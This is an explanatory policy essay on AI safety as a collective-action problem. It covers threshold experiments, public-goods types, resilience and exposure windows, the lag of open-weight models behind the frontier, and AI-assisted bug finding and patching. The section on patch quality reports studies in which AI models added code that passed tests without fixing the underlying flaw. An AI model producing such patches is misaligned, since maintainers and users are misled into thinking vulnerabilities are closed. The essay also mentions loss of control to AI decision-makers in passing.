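| It lay between $0 and $240 | 3 of 10 |
| Same, then a warning: between $84 and $156 | 4 of 10 |
| Same, then a warning: between $108 and $132 | 7 of 10 |

The difference between three and seven isn't statistically significant with so few groups, but the narrower warning did significantly raise contributions in the second half. Only two of the ten groups that received this warning gave the $132 ($22 per member) that would have made them completely safe.

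The groups that received no warning also cooperated more than their success rate suggests. They gave $101 on average, close to the joint optimum of $107 and far above the $11 expected from self-interest. Complete safety would have cost them all the money they had, so its cost explains their failures better than free riding does.

Mengesha applies the threshold experiments to AI, where developers disagree about how much risk is unacceptable and cannot see how others would respond. Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation collapses when the location of the threshold is uncertain, but not when the consequences of crossing it are. Mengesha mistakenly writes that either kind of uncertainty makes it collapse. If Barrett and Dannenberg's result holds for AI, developers could cooperate despite disagreeing about how bad a catastrophe would be, but not knowing how close it is would be a serious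 obstacle.

AI companies set their own thresholds, which are dangerous abilities that trigger stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies set them ad hoc and often rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot check, even though Anthropic itself describes safety as "a collective action problem". The paper proposes translating the companies' differing language into measurable minimum levels that auditors can verify. This would make it easier to see who is keeping to an agreement, but it would still be uncertain where the real danger begins. The 2014 results also suggest that reducing that uncertainty only a little may not change behaviour at all.

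Promises therefore need to be backed by penalties. Mengesha suggests that developers post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own declared triggers were met. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. When those restrictions cost a country more than it gains from free riding, it will want to join as long as it expects others to join too.

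### Is AI safety a public good?

Blomquist and colleagues find all three of Hirshleifer's types in AI safety. They treat common standards for assessing AI as a sum, basic monitoring in every country as a weakest link, and a breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified) as a best shot. The categories can overlap. Blomquist and colleagues warn that developers may move to countries with lighter rules, so common standards also have a weakest link.

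They also distinguish the outcome of safety work from its inputs. Everyone benefits if advanced AI causes no catastrophe, and no country can keep that benefit to itself. But the computing power, money and specialists that safety work requires are scarce, and those who control them can withhold them. The claim that AI safety is a public good is therefore true of the outcome but not of many of the inputs. Blomquist and colleagues raise three difficulties with putting it into practice.

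If safety is everyone's responsibility, it becomes harder to hold the leading developers and states accountable. Companies may also invest less in safety research if others expect them to pay for it and then share the results. Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with national and regional rules, which keep it clear who is responsible. Nuclear safety developed this way. The Three Mile Island accident led to improvements in the United States before it influenced international standards. The drawback is that this approach is slow, and Blomquist and colleagues also expect safety measures to be far harder to add once AI systems are in use.

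Another difficulty is that safety work overlaps with capabilities work. For example, research into how a model works internally can help people supervise it and build more powerful systems. Blomquist and colleagues think some work is easy to separate from capabilities, such as incident-response procedures, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms. Research on making models more reliable is much harder to separate. A public fund that pays for it may be subsidising a developer's next product, and companies have a reason to describe ordinary product improvements as safety work. Trusted intermediaries could share the safety findings while holding back sensitive details, but someone would have to decide which details are sensitive.

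The third difficulty is fairness to poorer countries. A few countries build the most advanced AI, but its harms could reach every country, and strict safety requirements might slow poorer countries' access to its benefits. Developing countries had similar fears about limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which gives every country duties but not the same ones. Fairness also has practical value when protection depends on the weakest link, because a country that cannot afford a standard, or considers it unjust, may fail to meet it, much like the small DNA supplier in the example.

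These are mostly objections to using the label to decide who should act or pay. Blomquist and colleagues themselves want the solution to fit the problem, and consider it a waste of time to negotiate an international agreement on something a single organisation could do well alone.

### Access and upkeep

A defence that could be a public good becomes a club good when its owner restricts access, as AI developers do with some of their most capable cybersecurity models. The harm from restricting access depends on how individual contributions combine. If one approved user writes and publishes a fix, everyone benefits from this "best shot", including those without access to the model. But if attackers are looking for the least protected water utility, a programme that excludes small utilities misses the ones that most need help.

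Price can exclude people as well. Tan and colleagues note that substantial use of the best AI coding agents often requires an expensive monthly subscription and the AI developer's own software. Using the same models through open-source tools can cost several times as much. These prices are a problem for unpaid maintainers, whose work protects everyone.

Releasing a model openly deals with only part of this, because users still have to pay to run it. Tan and colleagues compare such a model to a library where the books are free but the catalogue is so large that readers have to hire a guide.

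Open release also does not fund the model's upkeep. Searching for weaknesses, correcting bad behaviour and watching for new harms all need steady funding, which volunteers cannot reliably provide. The company behind an open-weight model can stop releasing new versions or put them under a stricter licence. Companies tend to withhold their training data, so outsiders cannot fully check their safety claims.

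Tan and colleagues therefore want public money to pay for running and improving open models as well as training them. Several of them belong to the Public AI Network, so their support for public AI is unsurprising. Still, upkeep is a problem for much simpler goods too. Blomquist and colleagues point out that shared testing tools, unlike clean air, need people to make and maintain them. A single grant may be enough to create such a tool, but keeping it useful takes contributions every year.

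### Matching the remedy to the good

In *Transnational Public Goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) find that suitable institutions increase cooperation in "weaker-link" and "better-shot" cases, which are milder versions of the weakest-link and best-shot extremes. The matches in the table below are approximate, and the table splits some kinds of infrastructure into separate tasks that belong to different types.

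| Infrastructure | Closest type | Reason | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared software: finding flaws and maintaining code | Sum | Every hour of work adds some security | Pooled money |
| Shared software: writing a particular fix | Best shot | One good fix serves all users | One funded provider |
| Screening of DNA orders | Weakest link | Attackers can go to the supplier that doesn't screen | Minimum standards, with help for small suppliers |
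| Early-warning network for pathogens | Sum | Each monitoring site adds coverage | Pooled money |
| Independent testing: developing the methods | Best shot | Every tester can use a published method | One funded provider, or several while the best approach is unknown |
| Independent testing: examining the models | Weakest link | One dangerous model that nobody tests can harm everyone | Minimum standards for all developers |
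| Verification of how computing power is used | Weakest link, with a threshold for starting | Owners of chips may refuse checks until enough others accept them | Binding pledges, then minimum standards |
| Identification of AI agents | Weakest link | Attackers can use a service that doesn't identify its agents | Minimum standards |
| Incident-response centre | Threshold | It needs enough money to operate around the clock | Binding pledges that take effect at a set total |
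| Fallback for essential services | Weakest link where services depend on one another | A power failure can also stop water and payments | Minimum standards, with pooled money for utilities that cannot afford them |

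## How much harm resilience can prevent, and where it falls short

A minimum standard or a shared repair fund is worth its cost only if it reduces the harm AI does. How much it can reduce depends on the stage at which it acts, from the creation of a dangerous capability to the final damage, and on whether it is ready in time.

### From a capability to its consequences

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to more users, one of them uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Prevention acts on the first two steps, and what the paper calls adaptation acts on the other three. Adaptation takes three forms: avoidance reduces the number of harmful uses, defence makes them less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage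 when they do.

Their running example is a criminal who uses an AI model to write spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to trick a particular person. In one version, the target is an arms manufacturer, and the first harm occurs if the criminal gets into its files. The wider impact comes if the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

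To avoid the attempt, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the government can threaten to punish such attacks. Bernardi and colleagues count punishment as avoidance, even though it comes after the crime, because its main purpose is to deter. For defence, the company can train its staff, flag suspicious emails and limit the most sensitive files to a few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them. As a remedy, it can plant false documents among the real ones. The government can also make it less attractive for employees to work for the foreign state, which may need their unwritten know-how to use the documents.

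Because each response works on what the one before it lets through, their effects multiply:

expected loss = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $3 million. The expected loss is $60 million. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the loss from each success, the expected loss falls to $7.5 million, even though none of the three is close to perfect. But AI makes attempts cheaper. If the number of attempts then rose tenfold, the expected loss would be $75 million, more than it was without any of these measures.

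Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on AI models because they expect those controls to become less effective. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, governments would have to oversee smaller and smaller developers. People can also cheaply strip the safeguards from some models. And controls block good uses along with bad ones, since a model without knowledge of virology is of little help to a medical student.

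The framework is a tool for generating ideas. Bernardi and colleagues also apply it to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but make no claims about the merits of the measures they list.

### The time limit

Societies have adapted to dangerous technologies before, but slowly. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi's shorter account for general readers, gives the example of road deaths, which rose with the number of cars and began to fall only around 1970. Seatbelts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped.

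With AI, the time available may be a matter of months. A dangerous capability usually appears first in a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, who can watch for misuse and cut users off. Once an open-weight model matches it, anyone can download the capability and run it unobserved. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards the interval as preparation time for defenders who have access to the closed models, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

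Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. Fist, Khan and colleagues put it at around eight months in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

Part of the difference comes from what counts as catching up. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score and estimates the uncertainty by recalculating that score many times from resampled results. Under its generous rule, an open model has caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch requires the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months.

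Epoch also says its figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and leading developers don't always release their best models. *how far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise it from four months to nearly eight. The match may be a coincidence, because that estimate comes from other data.

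Fist and colleagues also measure something slightly different. Their eight-month estimate covers Chinese as well as open-weight models and is based on "historical trends". It agrees with the estimate in *CAISI Places DeepSeek V4 Pro Behind the U.S. Frontier but Efficient* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, roughly eight months behind leading American models.

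The lag of open-weight models behind the frontier also varies by capability. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, the open-weight model Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for cybersecurity alone.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, best open-weight models | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
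| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Fist and colleagues | Chinese and open-weight models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

For cyberattacks, then, a lag of four to seven months is better supported than one of eight. AISI had measured six to ten months through most of 2025, and it warns that its newer result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Counting from April, a four-month lag would have ended in August, and an eight-month lag ends in December. A leak could end the lag at any time. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta began offering it to researchers on request.

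An invented example shows what a few months are worth. Suppose a capability spreads S months after it first appears, defences against it take D months, and each month in between costs society c. If D is larger than S, the loss is

L = c × (D − S)

and otherwise it is zero. Let c be $2 billion.

| | Capability spreads | Defences ready | Months exposed | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | Month 4 | Month 10 | 6 | $12 billion |
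| Defences three months faster | Month 4 | Month 7 | 3 | $6 billion |
| Spread three months slower | Month 7 | Month 10 | 3 | $6 billion |
| Both | Month 7 | Month 7 | 0 | $0 |
| Spread after eight months, as Fist and colleagues estimate | Month 8 | Month 10 | 2 | $4 billion |

In the example, speeding up defence by three months and slowing spread by three months each save $6 billion, but they have different costs and depend on different people. Slower spread is a weakest-link good, because the first open release ends the wait for everyone. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reports that Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, delayed releasing GLM-5.3's parameters while it completed safety work. Such a delay helps only if no other developer releases an equally capable model in the meantime, and it also holds up the model's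 good uses. Faster defence needs no agreement among developers, and each month saved is worth up to $2 billion.

A delay is also wasted if defenders don't use it. When Fist and colleagues applied their eight-month lag to Mythos, only about four months were left.

The formula treats defences as absent until month 10 and complete afterwards, but in practice organisations install them one by one. If protection grew steadily from nothing at the start to complete at month 10, 60% of the exposure would remain when the capability spread, and the loss would be $3.6 billion instead of $12 billion. Protecting the most exposed organisations first would reduce the loss further. But if some small utilities never installed the defences, leaving a tenth of the exposure in place, losses would continue indefinitely at $0.2 billion a month.

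### Measuring resilience

Knowing how long a country would stay exposed requires measuring how well prepared it is. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this, adapted from methods that governments and researchers use for natural disasters and other shocks. It sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a country more susceptible to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what the country can use immediately after a shock, such as emergency services. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the risk over the medium to long term, such as security standards.

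They tried the framework on Australia, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. These are some of the results:

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees had been attacked (average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries: 19.5%) | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people (OECD average: 4.6) |
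| Coping capacity | 1.8 million software developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, as a stand-in for security professionals | Two of six Queensland hospitals in a survey had held relevant training in the past year |
| Adaptive capacity | 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024 | No requirement for suppliers to screen synthetic DNA before sale |

The trial helped identify gaps. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that Australia may be able to improve its medical stockpiles, its screening of purchases that could be used for chemical or biological weapons, and its government cybersecurity. They did not attempt an overall score, and they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough because they had no definition of "enough" and no comparable results for other countries.

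Some of the indicators are also weak. Most people who write code on GitHub are not security professionals. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, puts Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index, but an audit found that 85% of government bodies fell short of required practices, so an assessment based on the index would look much better than one based on the audit.

Gandhi and colleagues call their choice of indicators "indicative only" and say it still needs conceptual and empirical support. Nobody has shown that countries that do better on these indicators suffer less harm from AI, or established how much weight each indicator deserves. The framework also leaves out loss of control over AI, because the definitions needed to assess how well a society could deal with it are underdeveloped.

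One partial test would be to compare countries' results before a common shock with their losses afterwards. A candidate is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which disrupted computer systems worldwide and cost Australia more than A$1 billion. Because it was an accident rather than an attack, it could test how well countries recover but not how well they keep attackers out. A more direct measure for planning would be how long essential services take to install an urgent fix, which is part of D in the exposure example. The framework's indicator for the uptake of fixes comes closest to this.

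Even a better index would show only that a country had bought the defences, not that they worked. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) acknowledges that there is still little evidence on whether they do.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Resilience helps least with irreversible harm, and it cannot remedy human extinction at all. The exposure formula assumes that losses build up month by month and stop when the defences are ready, but a single catastrophe during the exposed months could be permanent. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some risks could do irreversible damage if they go unchecked even temporarily, and that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. Among other remedies for loss of control, they propose that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles. That would work only while people still had the power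 to remove them.

Avoidance and defence can still help before the first harm occurs. If each month of exposure carried a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, shortening exposure from six months to three would reduce the total chance from 5.9% to 3.0%. Resilience can also keep a reversible harm from leading to an irreversible one. If a cyberattack shuts down a power grid, engineers can restart it, and backup generators can keep hospital patients from dying in the meantime.

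There is still a case for prevention despite these replies. Most people would find a 3% chance of catastrophe unacceptable. Where no defence is in sight, the period of exposure can't be shortened, and preventing the capability from being built or released is the only one of these approaches that can still work.

### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

If AI helps attackers more than defenders, better tools for both will leave society worse off. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement over which side benefits more. Hugging Face's Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, replies that attackers move faster, because a hospital can't adapt within a week as a ransomware gang can.

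They may both be right, because they are talking about different stages of defence. Creating a defence is a best-shot good, meaning that one success can serve everyone, as Delangue says. But installing it is up to each hospital, and the slow ones remain exposed. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Finding and fixing flaws faster can therefore help attackers too, unless the fixes are also installed faster.

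Cheap open-weight models also make it easier to attack often. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as the closed model Opus 4.5, at an estimated $46 per run rather than $85. However, these tests probably make attacks look easier than they are, since the simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

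Defenders have earlier access to the strongest closed models, an advantage that attackers mostly lack. It helps most if the people who maintain shared software and run essential services get that access and can quickly turn the capability they gain into protection. This is more plausible for software than for biology, where Fist and colleagues see a "massive offensive advantage". *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* more cautiously holds that, in general, it is hard to tell whether a given capability favours attackers or defenders.

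### Recklessness and excuses

Protection can make people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a developer's model is expected to do $100 million of harm, and $3 million of testing would halve that. The developer bears only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, so testing saves it $5 million and it runs the tests. If taxpayers first fund defences that halve the harm, testing would save the developer only $2.5 million, so it doesn't test. The harm is $50 million either way, and taxpayers have in effect paid to save the developer the $3 million cost of testing.

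The problem goes away if the developer bears the full cost. Testing then saves it $25 million even with the defences in place, so it tests, and the harm falls to $25 million. A legal duty to test would have the same result. Shared defences therefore work better alongside liability, charges or testing rules than as a substitute for them.

How strongly real developers would react is unknown. The road-safety example offers some reassurance. Deaths fell even as the number of vehicles grew, so drivers can't have cancelled out all the benefits of safer roads and cars by driving less carefully. But careless drivers risk their own lives, while most of the harm from a careless AI release may fall on others.

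Remedies that pay victims can make potential victims careless too. A company that expects full compensation for stolen data has less reason to protect it. Backup systems and rapid repairs don't create this problem, because they benefit only those who have them.

Developers might also use talk of resilience as an excuse to do less themselves. Bernardi and colleagues offer no such excuse, since they also want developers to test models before release, report their plans and risks, and release models in stages so that society has time to prepare.

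Fist and colleagues suggest that resilience could raise the level of risk at which governments would need to "pace" AI development, or shift resources away from the most dangerous research. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could adjust their safeguards to a country's preparedness, and that an AI system with some offensive cyber abilities might be a lower priority where cyber resilience is high. Both suggestions make sense if the resilience is real, but they give developers a reason to overstate it, and the indicators that might reveal this have not been validated.

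Adjusting safeguards by country also works only if the model stays where its developer deploys it. Once an open-weight model is public, an attacker can use it against any country, so good defences in Australia don't justify releasing it with weaker safeguards. A developer that wanted to rely on resilience would have to show that the defences work in the countries least able to afford them.

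## Finding and fixing flaws in shared software

A fix to shared software protects an organisation only once the organisation has installed it. First, someone has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, check that nobody has already reported it, and write a patch, which is a code change that removes the flaw. The project's maintainers then have to review the patch, accept it and release a new version. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the rest of this work, so flaws now accumulate at the later steps.

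In October 2026, two serious flaws became public in PHP, a free programming language for websites and web applications. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif had found one of them with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, had found both independently. OpenAI then led a two-month effort to support PHP's maintainers and prepare protections before the flaws were announced.

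The fixes came out on 21 October. Hacktron's *October's Critical CVEs, Two Weeks On* reports that Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier, and that Amazon does not know how the attacker got the details. The danger continued after the release. Some Palo Alto Networks firewalls run PHP in their management interface, which few people would expect, and attackers took over 24 of them. Confirmed break-ins were still much rarer than attempts, because an attacker has to adapt the method to each target.

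### What changed in spring 2026

Until early 2026, maintainers mainly complained that AI-written bug reports were bad. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool cURL, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 because the project was receiving so many poor ones. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the problem then shifted from the reports' quality to their number.

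The shift dates to that spring, according to Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which develops security standards and tools for open-source projects. Anthropic had just launched Project Glasswing, which gave a restricted group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. OpenAI followed with Daybreak, a programme that gives defenders access to its own security models. Daybreak now has two levels, Blue for general defence and Red for authorised research with more advanced models (Exame, 2026).

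A release of the Firefox browser on 21 April contained 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) estimates that the work behind the release took more than 100 developers roughly two months.

Newer AI models find more software bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave its models unrepaired code containing 21 known logic bugs, which are cases where software breaks a rule it should follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that gain probably comes from memory, because the newest models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet found none, Opus found one and Mythos found five.

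Searching for flaws is also cheap. In October, OpenAI examined 2,308 possible flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system behind Android phones and many data centres. It reproduced 1,724, and 948 could give an ordinary user full control of the machine, according to Mediafax's *Studiu OpenAI. Un sistem de inteligență artificială identifică aproape 1.000 de vulnerabilități*. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $700 per reproduced flaw. Fernholz notes in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that OpenAI spent about five times as much on a famous problem in fluid dynamics.

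An individual can do this too. Fernholz describes a startup founder with a hobbyist's interest in security who used an OpenAI model to examine code where he had once found a bug. Two hours later, he had found a flaw that could let an attacker take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

### Where the queue forms

It is now harder to confirm a suspected flaw than to find one. When the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, used AI agents to search for flaws, most of the effort went into separating real flaws from convincing false ones, Unchained reports. A conventional testing tool returns a crash that an engineer can inspect, whereas an agent returns a persuasive explanation with a severity rating and working code, so a false finding looks much like a real one.

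An unchecked report is a small negative externality, because the sender spends a few minutes on it and the maintainer may lose an afternoon. The sender can prevent this by checking the report first. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request, also tests its findings before sending them. It sent 372 reports to pancake, who maintains the code-analysis tool radare2 as a hobby, and pancake found no false positives.

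Duplicates are a separate burden, since even a correct report is useless if the flaw has already been reported. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said in May that the kernel's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. Even when OpenAI searched its own systems, 37% of the findings were duplicates, according to the company's *The defender's window is closing*.

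Even good, distinct reports take time to assess. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Poireault in August that its security inbox was receiving roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. If each took three hours to assess, the monthly work would have grown from 27 hours to 210, which is more than one full-time job, not including the time needed to write fixes.

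In June, OpenAI launched Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits, as a part of Daybreak that tries to take over this work. Engineers reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, and write and test patches, while the maintainers decide what to accept and when to disclose. In the first week, the engineers sent 19 projects a total of 64 changes, and maintainers had accepted 37 of them, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The company concluded that finding bugs was now easier than the rest of the work.

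Its public dashboard supports that view. The October figures below come from Exame, and the newer ones from Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*.

| | 25 October 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projects | 68 | 72 |
| Findings | 1,995 | 2,055 |
| Findings that still need a patch | 1,316 | 1,376 |
| Patches written | 679 | 679 |
| Patches accepted by maintainers | 466 | 472 |

Two-thirds of the findings have no patch, while maintainers have accepted about 70% of the patches that exist. More findings in this programme are therefore waiting for a patch than for maintainers to approve one. In the days between the two counts, the number of findings rose by 60 and the number of patches did not change. Work on patches may have paused, the dashboard may not have been updated, or engineers may be holding work back so that maintainers can keep up. One maintainer told Trail of Bits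 that it would take a while to get through all the findings.

Projects without such help are probably worse off. The head of the security company Endor Labs said in June that fewer than 5% of the thousands of open-source flaws validated in recent months had a patch, according to The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*. His company benefits if the problem looks urgent, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

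AI can shorten this queue as well as lengthen it. With the help of several AI models, pancake fixed about 200 of the 372 flaws in four days. But his employer had to give him a couple of weeks for the work, which few volunteers can count on. Fixing the flaws also uncovered more of them, because one report could lead to another four bugs of the same kind. The 372 reports grew to about 1,500 findings, some of them duplicates.

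After a project accepts a fix, somebody still has to copy it into each released version, and projects usually keep several of these alongside the main code that developers are working on. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses cases where this never happened. Users of the released version then remain exposed, while attackers can read the fix in the main code.

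Other programs may also contain their own copy of the flawed code. A fix for Brotli, a tool for decompressing data, came out the same week as the PHP release, and two weeks later developers were still adding it to software that bundles Brotli.

The last backlog is at the organisations that install updates. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October batch, up from the previous record of nearly 1,000 in September. Administrators have to test such updates before installing them, in case they break something. Attackers were known to be using only one of these flaws when the fixes came out, so the burden is lighter than the total suggests. Administrators with little time can start with the flaws that attackers already use, but AI is shortening the time before attackers use the others.

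Nobody publishes a good count of how many users have installed each fix. The Patch the Planet dashboard tracks fixes only until they are accepted. OpenAI found a gap between accepted and installed fixes even on its own systems, where it controls both steps.

### How good the patches are

More patches help only if they work, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models patch six complex flaws, sometimes giving them incomplete or wrong information, as a developer might. The models often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. On average, only 26% of the patches removed the flaw without causing other damage, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*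 (2026).

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports a patching success rate of about 71% on 63 flaws, up from about 52% for a 2025 model on the same set. The team ran each configuration only once, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Whether a project accepts a change matters less to users than what happens afterward. In October, Trail of Bits checked more than 130 changes that projects had accepted from Patch the Planet for regressions, meaning things that worked before a change and failed after it. It found 21, Exame reports. Sixteen affected how the software functioned, one its speed, and four building or testing it. Trail of Bits says none broke a security protection.

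That is up to 16 regressions per 100 changes, which is high for software that so many others depend on. But the figure comes from an internal review by the company that had helped write the patches. Engineers had also checked the AI's work, so the rate reflects what they and the AI did together. The review had no comparison group of patches that people wrote unaided, so it can't show whether AI made regressions more or less common.

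The security company Terra Security used a broader measure, searching public records for fixes that a later notice described as incomplete or possible to bypass. ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability 'maps'* reports that the share of open-source fixes on GitHub reported as broken within 90 days rose from below 0.5% to 2.3% after March 2026.

| Source | Patches | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
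| 1Password | AI patches for six complex flaws | 26% fixed the flaw without other damage |
| Team Atlanta | AI patches for 63 flaws | About 71% correct |
| Trail of Bits, reported by Exame | More than 130 accepted changes | 21 regressions |
| Terra Security, reported by ITPro | Open-source fixes on GitHub | 2.3% reported broken within 90 days |
| OpenAI | AI fixes to its own systems | 0.53% rolled back |

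The results differ partly because the later rows count only noticed failures in patches that were good enough to use. Terra does not attribute the rise directly to AI, and part of it may come from more people looking. Fixes for flaws that attackers are known to use turn out to be broken about four times as often as other fixes from the same companies, probably because more researchers study them. Google's Chrome team fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases with AI help but published no regression rate, as AppSec Santa (2026) points out.

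An incomplete patch can do more harm than a delay if nobody outside the project knows of the flaw, because it reveals the flaw without removing it. Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026) describes a flaw in the webmail program Roundcube that let attackers make the server contact private addresses. The developers blocked those addresses but missed other ways of writing them, and needed three more rounds of fixes to close the gaps. Attackers can learn from each published patch where the flaw is and how the developers understood it.

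This is a reason for a public fund not to pay by the patch. A provider that earns as much for a quick block as for repairing the cause will produce quick blocks. Engineers have less reason to rush if the fund pays for their time and sets aside some money for tests and later corrections.

### Akrites

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, launched Akrites on 25 June 2026 to give maintainers one partner instead of many separate parties reporting flaws. Akrites has about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Vodafone.

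Members' findings go to a shared response team, which checks them and removes duplicates. The team then works with the project's maintainers on a fix and prepares the public notice. Telling those who can fix a flaw before making it public is called coordinated disclosure. Every report starts at the strictest level of secrecy, visible only to the people working on that case. Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* explains that each additional party that knows of an unpatched flaw raises the odds of a leak.

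Some widely used packages no longer have a maintainer. Akrites promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" for these packages and release fixes itself. The promise covers only fixes for the latest version (Linux Foundation, 2026), so it does not help organisations that still run an older one. Those organisations may be the least able to upgrade. The promise also gives companies that rely on an abandoned package less reason to take over its maintenance, though few were doing so anyway.

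Each member chooses one of three tiers (Associate, General or Premier) with different fees and benefits, and donates between one and ten engineers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund for open-source security, provided the initial money. The requirement to contribute is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, because a company that gives nothing cannot be a member. Such a company can still use the fixes, so free riding remains possible.

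About 20 members would donate between 20 and 200 staff in total. That is not many, given that more than 100 developers worked on one browser for two months. Robinson, also Akrites' chief technology officer, said thousands of reports arrived within two months of the launch and estimated that 30% were duplicates. Even if there were only 2,000 reports, about 1,400 would be distinct, or 7 to 70 per engineer. AI tools will help, and Akrites plans to use them to remove duplicates and write patches.

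The main platform builds on VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's existing system for coordinating the disclosure of flaws. Robinson planned a security audit and a trial with partly artificial data, and expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September. Whether it started on time is unclear. OpenAI, an Akrites member, led the response to the PHP flaws that autumn, although Akrites exists to handle such cases.

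Akrites set itself a demanding test in its founding letter, pledging to measure success by how many users install patches rather than how many patches it publishes. If it reports how many users install them, it will fill the largest gap in the evidence.

### Several clearinghouses

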